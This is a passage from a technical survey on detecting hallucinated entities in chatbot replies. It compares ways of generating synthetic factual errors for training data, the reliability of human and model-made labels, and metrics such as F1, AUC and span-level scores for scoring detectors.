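Kryściński and colleagues put dates and all other numbers into one group and replaced each with another from the same article. In their example, a $12.6 million lien becomes a $3.45 million one, which is plausible. The same rule could also replace a year with a sum of money, an error readers could spot without seeing the article.

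Natural errors in numbers can be much closer to the truth than random swaps. Kryściński and colleagues quote an article that says *Space Invaders* was developed in the late 1970s, and a model's summary of it that gives the year as 1970. Swapping in another number from the article at random would produce an error this close only by luck.

FADE's recipes can change a date only if the date is an entity in the graph, as a release year may be. BM25 compares the words in the facts attached to each year, not the years' numerical values, so it favors a year whose films are described in similar words, even if that year is decades away. The intrinsic recipes ignore types, so they could also replace a film's title with its release year and produce "Christopher Nolan directed 2008". The groups of related types used for the grouped errors include no dates or numbers. The recipes also cannot search for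 a replacement for a number with no triples, such as the "three" in "I've seen it three times".

Numbers also have many correct forms. If a film came out in 1995, replacing "1995" with "the 1990s" makes the reply vaguer but not false. A filter that only checks whether the new text differs from the old would let this reply through, mislabeled as false.

Weak coverage of numbers is a drawback because current models often get them wrong. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that entities in model-written text, especially numbers and dates, had relatively high hallucination rates. The measure is rough because it counts every entity in a false statement as hallucinated, even a correct date beside a wrong name. The paper's own test set uses moderate numerical shifts, which are closer to the *Space Invaders* error. Whether a shift is moderate depends on the quantity, since ten years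 is a large error in a film's release date but a small one in the age of a cathedral.

### Swaps that leave a reply true

A swap is supposed to make a reply false or unsupported, but the reply sometimes stays true. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote the novel *Good Omens* together. Suppose a worker wrote that Pratchett is its author. Gaiman is a natural candidate for a soft swap, since he also writes fantasy and co-wrote the book. FADE's filter rejects only entities within one link of Pratchett, and Gaiman is two links away, through the book, so the filter accepts him unless another relation connects the two men directly. The new reply is true, and the graph may support it, but the label marks Gaiman's name as a hallucination.

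Dziri and colleagues centre their filter on the topic of the conversation instead. If the topic were *Good Omens*, the filter would catch this case, as long as the graph lists both authors. No filter can catch a fact that is missing from the graph, and the graph behind OpenDialKG is far from complete. The risk is greatest for soft swaps, because they use the most similar entity available, and similar entities are the most likely to share a fact.

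Other replies make no factual claim that a swap could falsify. If a worker wrote "I love Stephen King", replacing King with another novelist changes the opinion but doesn't introduce a factual error.

### Clean replies that may not be clean

Unchanged replies can also introduce labeling errors. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) notes that methods of this kind assume that corrupted texts are non-factual and human-written originals are factual. The second assumption is doubtful for OpenDialKG, because 54.8% of its responses contain unsupported entity mentions. The training labels treat these mentions as correct, along with any unsupported names that a swap leaves untouched in a corrupted reply.

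These labels therefore mark unsupported names as right in some replies and wrong in others, so a classifier trained on them can separate the two only by other signs, such as how well a name fits the conversation. Dziri and colleagues' classifier flagged only 5.2% of the human replies in their test data. That figure and the 54.8% may not cover the same selection of replies, but the gap is so wide that the classifier probably learned to detect swaps rather than missing support.

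Ignoring the extra names is often right for a classifier meant to check factuality, since an unsupported name can still be true. But if the classifier is meant to check faithfulness to the supplied knowledge, training on these labels leads it to overlook the names it should report.

### How well people agree with the labels

To check their automatic labels, Das and colleagues took 150 items from the test split of each mixture, 600 in all, shuffled them, and had at least three crowd workers label each one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 among the workers and averaged 0.76 between the workers and the automatic labels.

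Das and colleagues call this very high agreement, but the difference between the two figures suggests that the workers sometimes agreed with each other against the label. The paper does not report whether they accepted swapped replies, faulted unchanged ones, or did both. An alpha of 0.76 does not mean that 24% of the labels are wrong, because the measure corrects for chance.

Das and colleagues decided against a larger check because their recipes are "purely deterministic". The recipes are not entirely deterministic, since the grouped one picks a type at random. More importantly, a fixed rule guarantees only that the label records where a swap took place, not that the new sentence is false. They then built a human-verified test set of 500 items, of which 300 come from this sample of the synthetic mixtures and 200 from the earlier study of GPT-2's replies.

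In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three linguistics students re-annotate 227 turns from four dialogue datasets, including FADE, by checking each claim against the supplied evidence. The students disagreed with the original label in 60 turns (26.4%). In 52 of these, they found unverifiable content in turns originally labelled as having none. Of the 52, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The 26.4% figure is not an estimate of how many of FADE's labels are wrong, because Lewis and colleagues give no separate figure for FADE and deliberately included extra contradictions and refusals to answer.

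Lewis and colleagues also ran their automatic method, which flags a turn if any claim in it lacks support, on 639 turns from FADE's observed mixture. Depending on which of eight language models did the checking, it matched the labels in 62% to 66% of turns. If those turns had the same proportions as the full mixture, labeling every turn clean would have matched about 72%. Missed swaps may explain part of the shortfall, but a strict checker is also marked wrong whenever it correctly flags an unsupported claim in a reply that FADE counts as clean.

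## How are language models used to write the errors?

The rules behind FADE depend on a knowledge graph, which a chatbot that answers from ordinary documents doesn't have. The swaps can also read oddly, and rules cover few kinds of error, mostly changes to entities and noun phrases according to *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) describes a model trained on sentences in which random words were swapped with others of the same part of speech. The model did well on new swaps of this kind, but not on test sets built in two other ways.

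Since 2023, researchers have had language models write many of the errors, because a model needs only a reply, the supporting facts and an instruction to make the reply false. Researchers still create errors rather than collect natural ones because, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* explains, natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate, and they differ from model to model.

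### HaluEval: ChatGPT as writer and filter

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false replies to 10,000 OpenDialKG conversations. They gave it the conversation, the relevant knowledge and the true reply, and asked for a response that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT could replace the true entity with a highly similar one, a dissimilar one, or a dissimilar one of a different type. These options correspond to FADE's three main extrinsic types. The worked example for the first replaces Nolan with Spielberg in the conversation about *The Dark Knight*.

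ChatGPT wrote two candidate replies for each conversation, one from a single complete instruction and one after receiving the instruction in parts. It then had to pick the "best and correct" response. The examples in the prompt for this choice paired a true reply with a false one, but both of ChatGPT's candidates were false. Li and colleagues expected it to pick the one that looked closer to the truth, leaving them with the error that was harder to detect.

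Of the 10,000 false replies, 8,330 have the label "similar entity", 1,196 "dissimilar entity" and 474 "different type". Similar entities make up 83% of the false replies, compared with 63% of GPT-2's natural errors of these three types. The filter selects for plausible replies, which may explain the difference. The set has no intrinsic category, and it pairs each false reply with a true one without marking the false words. Li and colleagues report no human check of these replies, and they acknowledge that quality depends on how well ChatGPT follows complex instructions.

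Li and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could recognise the false replies. It missed 891 of them in the dialogue data. Replies labelled "similar entity" made up 52% of the misses but 83% of the data, so ChatGPT missed them at a lower rate than the others. Li and colleagues nevertheless concluded that this pattern was the main source of failure, because it accounted for over half of the misses.

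### Rewriting a chatbot's own replies

FADE and HaluEval both start from replies that people wrote, whereas a detector in use reads replies from a chatbot. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, started from chatbot replies instead:

1. GPT-4 played the chatbot. It received the triples and the conversation from OpenDialKG and wrote the next reply. The researchers collected 2,000 such replies for training.
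2. GPT-4 then edited a detail in each reply to make it inconsistent with the knowledge or the conversation. It could remove, replace or add a short piece of information, but had to keep the length similar and make the error hard to notice. The prompt did not list any types of error.
3. In a separate rewrite, GPT-4 edited the reply so that the knowledge and conversation supported every word.
4. The researchers trained T5-base, a language model with 223 million parameters, to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones.

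The third step is there because a chatbot's own replies are often unfaithful, so they cannot simply serve as the clean examples.

For testing, crowd workers rated another 402 replies from the simulated chatbot, whose errors were natural, on a scale from −2 (strong hallucination) to +2 (completely factual) with no zero. The 312 replies with clear ratings became the test set, with 180 faithful and 132 hallucinated. The other 90 were used for tuning. Annotators agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.583 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The test set was probably easier than real use because it left out the doubtful cases.

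The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with question answering | 0.536 | 60.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.579 | 0.93 |
| G-Eval | 0.608 | 2.79 |
| SCALE | 0.687 | 0.22 |
| T5-base trained on FADE | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| T5-base trained on HaluEval | 0.702 | 0.20 |
| T5-base trained on the rewrites | 0.762 | 0.20 |

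The first four methods needed no training on hallucination data. SelfCheckGPT samples several replies and checks whether they agree, G-Eval prompts GPT-4 for a rating, and SCALE checks whether any chunk of the supplied context supports the reply.

Training on the rewrites gave a score 0.06 higher than training on HaluEval, but the two training sets differ in their clean replies as well as their errors. When Zhang and colleagues used the chatbot's unedited replies as the clean examples, the score fell to 0.683, slightly below HaluEval's. Better errors alone would therefore not have produced the advantage, which depended on using faithful rewrites as the clean examples.

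Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on BEGIN, a set of replies from four dialogue systems that draw on longer passages of text. BEGIN has a third label for generic replies, so GPT-4 also wrote a vague version of each reply. The resulting detector had a macro-F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.459 for a detector trained on the best earlier synthetic data and 0.323 for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. The researchers then merged the labels into two classes and tested the detector trained on OpenDialKG, without any training on BEGIN. It scored 0.518, while GPT-4 scored 0.543 and random guessing scored 0.455.

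### Choosing the error and matching the style

Zhang and colleagues left the type of error open, but Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) specified it in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* so that developers could target errors seen in their own applications. Each prompt describes one pattern of error and gives one example. They used three patterns: irrelevant content, nonsensical responses and "entity inconsistency", in which the model replaces the true entity with a dissimilar one.

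In the example of entity inconsistency, a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". In the good reply, the speaker names Chris Brown as the singer and 2010 as the year of release, and admits to not knowing the meaning. The false reply replaces Chris Brown with LeBron James, a basketball player, so a detector could reject the sentence without any evidence about the song. The prompt also contains only the conversation and the good reply, with no knowledge triples, so nothing in it ensures that the replacement contradicts a supplied fact.

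For each conversation and pattern, the model wrote three candidate replies. The same model then scored them from 1 to 10, with higher scores for replies that were more hallucinated and more plausible. The highest-scoring candidate went into the dataset. Xie and colleagues asked for scores rather than a direct choice because language models tend to choose an option because of its position in a list.

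They also tried to match the style of the false replies to that of the true ones, because a detector could otherwise learn to rely on differences such as sentence length instead of finding errors. Claude 3 Sonnet read the true replies in batches and listed features of their style, then merged the lists until only a few features remained. For OpenDialKG, these included short, informal replies and a willingness to admit not knowing something. The prompt then included these features as writing guidelines. They had little effect on detection. On style-matched test data from OpenDialKG, a detector trained on replies written with the guidelines had an F1 of 0.920, compared with 0.911 without them.

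Xie and colleagues applied the method to three dialogue datasets, OpenDialKG, ReDial and SalesBot. Each of six language models produced 3,000 false replies per dataset, to go with 1,000 true ones. The detectors were versions of RoBERTa, a small text classifier. Some were trained on one model's errors and others on an equally large mixture of different models' errors. The table gives their F1, averaged over the three datasets.

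| Test data | Errors from one model | Errors from several models |
|---|---|---|
| Same writing model or mixture | 0.938 | 0.924 |
| Other writing models | 0.846 | 0.878 |
| Other dialogue datasets | 0.867 | 0.858 |

Prompted language models averaged only 0.613. If the test data kept the ratio of three false replies to one true reply, flagging every reply would score about 0.86, so the figures in the lower rows are less impressive than they look.

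The third test left one pattern out of the training data. Xie and colleagues describe the average loss as small, but the loss for entities was large. On OpenDialKG, F1 on entity inconsistency fell from 0.858 to 0.451 when the detector had not trained on that pattern, while leaving out either of the other two patterns barely changed the score for that pattern. When several models wrote the errors, F1 on entity inconsistency fell much less, from 0.829 to 0.762. So a detector that has learned to spot irrelevant or nonsensical replies may still miss a wrong name. All of these test errors were synthetic, and Xie and colleagues warn that performance in production may differ.

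### Small edits with exact labels

None of these methods records which words are false. More recent ones do, by having the model propose an edit instead of a whole new reply. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built 74,285 examples in this way, about half of them hallucinated, and trained detectors on them. Their sources are code, the output of software tools, research papers and web documents rather than dialogue, but the procedure would work on any grounded reply:

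1. They start from a correct answer and the context that supports it.
2. They give a language model one category of error (contradiction, fabricated reference or unsupported addition) and one subtype, such as entity, temporal, numerical or relational.
3. The model returns one or two edits, each consisting of the original words and their replacement. Each replacement must be as small as possible, and the edits together must change less than 30% of the answer. The error must be detectable from the context alone.
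4. A program makes the replacements and records the exact position of the new words.
5. Automatic checks discard an attempt if, for example, the original words occur more than once, the edit is too broad, or it contains a hint such as "incorrect".

Only about half of the attempted edits to code passed. Specifying a single error type also avoids a problem reported in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), where ChatGPT confused the types when asked to insert several at once. ChatGPT wrote entity errors well but struggled to make subtler types plausible.

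When Kovács and colleagues trained their detectors on code, they also prompted the detectors to explain each false span. They included this request in the clean examples as well as the hallucinated ones, so that a detector couldn't learn the label from whether the prompt contained it.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates errors by making small edits to conversations about Korean finance. GPT-4o writes both the customer's and the assistant's turns, and a model then changes a key word or phrase in one turn. For contradictions, the change may be a wrong number, a misunderstood financial term, an altered modifier or a conflict with an earlier turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both write errors for the test set, so that it doesn't reflect the patterns of a single model, but only GPT-4o writes those for the training set.

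Another way to create an error is to edit the evidence instead of the answer. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev et al., 2026) sometimes leaves a chatbot's answer unchanged and alters one to three values in the tool output it relies on, so that the answer contradicts its source. The answer then contains no trace of the edit. However, it may still be true, so these examples can teach a detector about faithfulness to the source but not about factuality.

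### The running example under each method

The table shows how each method could make the reply about *The Dark Knight* false. The first two false replies follow FADE's rules, and the third is the example in HaluEval's prompt. The others are invented to fit the instructions of Zhang, Kovács and Ivanov.

| Method | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Christopher Nolan was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | True |
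| FADE, extrinsic soft | **Steven Spielberg** was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | The name is false |
| FADE, intrinsic hard | **United States of America** was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | The name is false |
| HaluEval | Steven Spielberg was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | The reply is false |
| Zhang, hallucinated | Christopher Nolan was the director and sole writer. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | The reply is false |
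| Zhang, faithful | Christopher Nolan was the director. | The reply is true |
| Kovács, entity edit | Christopher **McQuarrie** was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. | The surname is false |
| Ivanov, edited evidence | The original reply, with knowledge that now lists Spielberg as the director | "Christopher Nolan" is false |

For this reply, a rule and a language model can produce the same error, and the rule takes less computation. But a language model can also write errors that contain no wrong name, such as the "sole writer" reply. That reply is false because, in HaluEval's version of the knowledge, Nolan wrote the screenplay with his brother.

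The faithful rewrite drops *Insomnia* and *Inception* because the supplied facts mention neither film. HaluEval's prompt still presents the original reply as true, even though OpenDialKG's human replies can contain unsupported names. Making the smallest possible edit can also leave only part of a name labeled as the error. A detector trained on such labels would score lower on a test that counts the full name as the error.

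### Cost, label quality and realism

Zhang and colleagues paid $0.008 for each synthetic reply on OpenDialKG and $0.20 for each human annotation. At those prices, two rewrites of each of 2,000 replies cost about $32, while human labels for 4,000 replies would cost $800. Discarded attempts add to the cost of synthetic data, though usually not by much. Cho and colleagues kept 85.2% of their training dialogues after a language model checked the inserted errors, and *HAD* (2025) reports a pass rate of 82.3% for errors that GPT-4o wrote and then checked.

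The labels are less reliable when a model has to make a reply true than when it has to make one false. Zhang and colleagues checked the rewrites of 100 chatbot replies by hand. Only 5% of the versions meant to be hallucinated were faithful, but only 51% of the versions meant to be faithful actually were, compared with 41% of the original replies. Nearly half of the clean training examples may therefore have had the wrong label, although they still improved the detector. A single controlled edit gives more reliable labels. Ivanov and colleagues had ten annotators check 500 examples, and the annotators agreed with 97% of the "clean" labels and 96% of the labels for contradicted values.

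Even when an edit is recorded exactly, the marked span can include too many words. Kovács and colleagues reviewed their whole test set for code, with help from a language model, and tightened the boundaries of 235 spans, roughly one in eight. They did not review the training data in this way, so it probably still has similar faults.

To compare how realistic the errors were, Zhang and colleagues sorted those from each source by hand. In the simulated chatbot's own replies, 54% of the errors added an attribute to an entity and only 5% brought in a new entity. In FADE, 15.6% added an attribute and 67.5% brought in a new entity, while in Zhang and colleagues' rewrites the figures were 53% and 16%. The rewrites are therefore much closer to what GPT-4 got wrong, although 31% of the chatbot's errors fitted none of the categories. The 5% understates the share of false entity mentions, because a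 wrong release year could count as an attribute.

HaluEval fell in between, with 43.5% added attributes and 37% new entities. All three of its patterns require ChatGPT to replace an entity, but ChatGPT seems often to have made some other change, so the pattern labels may not describe the errors HaluEval contains.

Language models also tend to reuse the same phrasing. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the examples of one error type ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". A detector could have learned to recognize that sentence instead of the error, so they reworded these endings before release.

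## How are real responses labelled and detectors scored?

Synthetic errors come with labels, but for natural errors somebody has to read the chatbot's reply, look up each name, date and number, and decide which ones are wrong. Detectors are used to catch natural errors, so a detector's test set needs hand-labelled natural errors even if its training data is synthetic.

### Why human labels are slow and unreliable

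Annotators label entities by dividing a text into meaningful units and checking each unit against a reliable source. Yeh and colleagues note that this takes time and expertise, and that people judge the same text differently. Biographies in their data average 120 units.

Trained annotators still make many mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), 18 annotators fluent in English judged, sentence by sentence, whether the documents supplied to language models supported the models' answers. The documents averaged 9,300 characters, and the longest had 94,000. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

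The researchers therefore collected more votes. In the first round, they started with two annotators per sentence and added two more, then another two, if there was no clear majority. For the remaining two-thirds of the data, they dropped the weakest annotators and collected three votes per sentence. They counted an answer as unfaithful if any of its sentences was, so a single wrong sentence label can reverse the label of a long answer.

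### HalluEntity: moving labels from facts to words

Yeh and colleagues saved much of this labour by reusing older labels from FActScore, which supplied 183 biographies by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), split into atomic facts that were each marked true or false. They removed those in which ChatGPT had refused to answer, which left 157. They labelled the entities in two examples by hand and put these in a prompt for GPT-4o. GPT-4o then divided each biography into entities and gave each entity the label of the matching fact, and Yeh and colleagues checked and corrected the results themselves. The dataset is called HalluEntity, which also became the title of the published paper (2025).

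The transfer is simple when a fact contains one name or date that could be wrong, but harder when a false fact links two real names, as in the *Crescendo* example.

In HalluEntity, the share of words labelled as hallucinated rises through the sentence, from 9% of the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% of the last six. A rule that gave later words higher hallucination scores would therefore beat chance without any knowledge of the facts. HalluEntity also covers only one model and one kind of text. People's names had the lowest error rate of any entity type, 13.4%, probably because the prompt gave ChatGPT the name of the person to write about.

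### FineDialFact: atomic facts from conversations

For dialogue, Gupta, Wu and colleagues had built *DialFact*, a benchmark of 22,245 claims with one verdict per response, and BEGIN and FaithDial also label whole replies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FineDialFact*, instead labelled each atomic fact within a reply:

1. They took conversations from the test sets of OpenDialKG and HybriDialogue, a dataset of information-seeking conversations based on tables and text.
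2. Several models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT, wrote the next reply. The prompt asked for a response consistent with the facts, so the errors are natural. The researchers mixed in human replies from the original datasets.
3. A Llama model split each reply into atomic facts, and a search model retrieved Wikipedia passages for each fact.
4. Two annotators independently chose the most relevant passages and labelled the fact. A third settled disagreements.

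| Label | HybriDialogue | OpenDialKG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 181 | 200 | 381 |
| Refuted | 55 | 42 | 97 |
| Not enough information | 264 | 258 | 522 |

The first two annotators gave the same label to 78.2% of the facts from HybriDialogue (Cohen's kappa 0.615) and 78.8% of those from OpenDialKG (kappa 0.633). Over half of the facts ended up as "not enough information". The instructions for the tested models also put opinions and questions in this class, so it includes more than unsupported claims. Only 97 facts contradict the evidence, too few for fine comparisons of how well detectors catch such errors.

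The splitting step also adds noise. Annotators gave the splits of 100 samples an average score of 0.883 out of 1. In one bad split, a list of the BBC's regional channels became "facts" such as "BBC One Scotland", which contain no checkable claim.

The table gives the F1 of some of the models that Chen, Li and colleagues tested.

| Model and method | HybriDialogue | OpenDialKG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple prompt | 0.409 | 0.514 |
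| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on GPT-4o's labels and reasoning | 0.707 | 0.835 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.703 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning with examples | 0.750 | 0.862 |

In the version published in May 2026, the best F1 on HybriDialogue is 0.74. The small Llama model improved the most, with only 3,000 training examples, all from OpenDialKG. These are older models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current ones could do.

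It is also unclear how much higher accuracy can go. GPT-4o's best accuracy on HybriDialogue was 80.4%, slightly above the rate at which the first two annotators agreed. Some of the remaining errors are matters of judgment. In one conversation, a speaker gives the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, while Wikipedia has 80,698. The official label is "refuted". The model Qwen3-32B gave the same label under one prompt, but under another it accepted 80,000 as a reasonable rounding, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

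### Labels from a model with web search

Obeso and colleagues needed labels for thousands of long answers, far more than people could check. They automated the whole job:

1. They collected prompts from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and wrote about ten times as many of their own. The new prompts cover specialised topics, biographies, research citations and famous court cases.
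2. The model under study answered each prompt. An added instruction asked it for as many specific details as possible, so that its answers would contain many names, dates and numbers.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet read the answer, picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".
4. A program looked for each entity in the original answer, word for word, and discarded any it couldn't find.
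5. The researchers merged "not supported" and "insufficient information" into a single class, hallucinated.

The fourth step guards against hallucinations by the annotating model. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, the model flags a $5 million investment in Facebook by Accel Partners, but the answer never mentions Accel Partners.

Because of the merger in the last step, a "hallucinated" label means only that Claude did not confirm the entity, so a true but obscure detail can also get this label. But Claude's instructions were to ignore "small technicalities" and look for things the model had clearly made up. Claude would probably have accepted the rounded capacity of the Stade de France, so the same sentence could be labelled an error in one dataset and correct in the other.

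Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in three ways. First, a person searched for evidence on 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%.

For the second check, a language model reworded Wikipedia passages as conversation and then inserted subtle errors, such as wrong dates or misattributed quotations, at recorded positions. The pipeline found 729 of the 904 errors inserted across 100 passages (80.6%). It missed the other 175 because it didn't extract them as entities, but it correctly labelled every inserted error that it did extract. On correct text, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted. Performance on real responses may be worse, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to look up than the details a model invents.

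Third, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 of the test answers. The measured AUC of their detectors rose by only about 0.01. The results therefore depend little on which of the two Claude models labels the answers, although both models could make the same mistakes.

### What noisy labels do to a score

Obeso and colleagues score their detectors only on entities that the pipeline extracted. Errors that the pipeline missed do not affect the score, so reported recall is the share of errors found by the pipeline that a detector also catches.

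When the labelling pipeline wrongly flags correct entities, it limits the score a detector can get. Suppose a test set has 1,000 entities, 200 of them false, and the pipeline labels all 200 correctly but also flags 15.8% of the 800 correct ones. It then labels 326 entities as hallucinations, 126 of them wrongly. Against these labels, a perfect detector that flags exactly the 200 false entities would have a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of 0.76. If it gave all correct entities the same low score, its AUC would be 0.81.

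The best detectors that Obeso and colleagues trained are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They have an AUC of about 0.90. They could exceed the limit in this example if their test data contained a larger share of errors or if the pipeline produced fewer mistaken flags on natural text. But the same pipeline labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may also have learned some of its mistakes, which the test would count as correct.

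Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues showed how large such an effect can be by scoring the same detectors against several sets of test labels. One detector, a language model prompted with a few examples, had an F1 of 0.692 on the human-verified labels. When the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, its F1 fell to 0.613. When they replaced the human-verified labels with an automated judge's, it rose to 0.929, even though the judge was right only 74.9% of the time. The detector used the judge's prompt with three examples added, so the two made many of the same mistakes.

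The bias also distorts comparisons between detectors. A fine-tuned model, which shared less with the judge, scored 0.663 on human labels and 0.708 on the judge's. The gap between it and the prompted detector was 0.03 on human labels and 0.22 on the judge's. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of detectors for small models, warns against treating any single automated labeller as the truth. It recommends first checking whether the accuracy a labeller assigns to a model falls within the range published elsewhere.

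### One reply scored in four ways

Even with perfect labels, a detector's overall score depends on what the metric counts. Take the reply "Steven Spielberg was the director. He also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*", in which only the director's name is labelled false. Suppose a detector flags every word that it scores above 0.5, and it produces the scores below, with all other words under 0.1.

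| Entity | Label | Score of each word |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Spielberg | False | 0.2, 0.9 |
| *Insomnia* | Correct | 0.6 |
| *Inception* | Correct | 0.2 |

Utterance-level F1 treats the whole reply as one item. The detector flagged something in a faulty reply, so it scores a success. It would have scored the same by flagging only *Insomnia*, which is the wrong part of the reply.

Token-level F1 scores each word separately. The detector caught "Spielberg", missed "Steven" and wrongly flagged *Insomnia*, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Longer entities count for more under this metric, so a 13-token false citation counts 13 times as much as a one-token false year.

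Entity-level AUC needs one score per entity. Obeso and colleagues use the highest token score in the entity, which gives 0.9 for Spielberg, 0.6 for *Insomnia* and 0.2 for *Inception*. Spielberg, the false entity, outranks both correct ones, so the AUC is 1.0. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores instead. Spielberg then scores 0.55, below *Insomnia*, and the AUC drops to 0.5 although the detector hasn't changed. The maximum suits errors that show up in a single word, but a long, correct entity is more likely to score high by accident because it has more tokens.

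Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of false entities the detector catches when its threshold is set so that it flags at most a given share of correct entities, often 10%. Here, a threshold of 0.7 removes the false alarm and keeps the hit, so recall is 1.0. This metric is closer to practice than AUC, which also averages over thresholds that produce too many false alarms for anyone to use.

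### Why most flags can be wrong

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe in Obeso and colleagues' tests found 72% of the hallucinated entities at a false positive rate of 10%. Neither figure gives the precision, which for entities, as for whole replies, also depends on how common errors are:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the share of entities that are false.

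Suppose a chatbot mentions 1,000 entities and 5% of them are false. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 35 of the 50 false entities, but also flags 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 35 of its 130 flags, or about 27%, are right. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of false entities.

| Share of entities that are false | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 0.39 |
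| 15% | 55% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 75% | 0.72 |

In the first row, the detector's false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 3.7% for half of its flags to be correct.

F1 scores from test sets with different error rates are hard to compare. When Yeh and colleagues grouped their biographies by the share of hallucinated entities, every method had an F1 of about 0.2 in the group with the smallest share, partly because so few entities were hallucinated. For each method, they also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test data. A developer has to fix the threshold in advance and should expect a lower score.

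To show the effect of rare errors, Yeh and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about 0.15, the share of errors in the data. Scoring entities by the entropy of the model's word predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, gave 0.18, barely better than guessing. The best of their five methods, which had an AUC of 0.78, reached 0.40.

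### Where an error begins and ends

Obeso and colleagues note that labelled spans are often longer than the actual mistake. In their example, a model gets someone's year of birth wrong, and one annotator may mark "born in 2002" while another marks only "2002". Both are reasonable, but the choice between them can greatly change a detector's score.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared several ways of scoring marked spans. Exact match accepts a span only if both ends are right. Character F1 applies precision and recall to single characters, and character IoU divides the number of characters that both sides marked by the number that either side marked. Belikova and Rykov added a metric of their own, Span Coverage F1, which is the harmonic mean of two shares:

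- the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely inside a labelled span;
- the share of labelled spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans.

The next table applies these metrics to the year of birth, counting spaces as characters.

| Metric | Label "born in 2002", detector marks "2002" | Label "2002", detector marks "born in 2002" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
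| Character IoU | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 0 |

Span Coverage F1 is designed to accept a marked span that covers only part of a labelled error, but to reject one that includes text the annotator left unmarked.

Belikova and Rykov tested how much this matters on real annotations, using 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a test set that keeps the separate markings of about eleven annotators per example. In 22.3% of the cases where two annotators marked different text, one annotator's spans were narrower versions of the other's. The researchers then scored each annotator's spans as if they were a detector's output, comparing them with either the text that a majority of the other annotators had marked or all the text that any of them had marked. In a separate stress test, an artificial detector marked a single character in each labelled span.

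| Metric | Person against majority | Person against all marked text | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The same human markings score anywhere from 0.07 to 0.75, depending on the metric. Even a careful person scores poorly under exact match, so a machine's low exact-match score may reflect disagreement about boundaries more than a failure to find errors. Span Coverage F1 has the opposite problem and is too lenient. The one-character detector earned a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the labelled text.

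### Which metrics to report together

Belikova and Rykov recommend pairing Span Coverage F1 with character F1 or character IoU. Span Coverage F1 measures whether a detector's marks fall within the labelled errors, while the character metrics measure how much of each error the marks cover, and both are needed to evaluate a detector that highlights words for a reader.

A detector that scores whole entities needs a different set:

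- AUC, with a note on whether an entity's score is the maximum or the average of its tokens' scores;
- recall at a stated false positive rate, together with the share of false entities in the test data, so that readers can work out the precision for a chatbot with a different error rate;
- precision and F1 at a threshold chosen on separate data.

If the system will block or rewrite whole replies, evaluations should also report utterance-level F1, because a detector with few false alarms per entity can still flag most long replies. If false alarms are independent and the false positive rate is 10% per entity, a reply with ten correct entities has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm.

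Papers should also describe the labels behind their scores, including how often the labeller misses errors and how often it flags correct text. If some labels mean only that nobody could check the claim, papers should report the share of those labels separately. *Fine-Refine* (2026), which describes a method for correcting chatbot replies, does this on OpenDialKG and HybriDialogue by reporting the proportion of facts labelled "not enough information" beside its main fact score.

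## How is a text classifier trained to flag entities?

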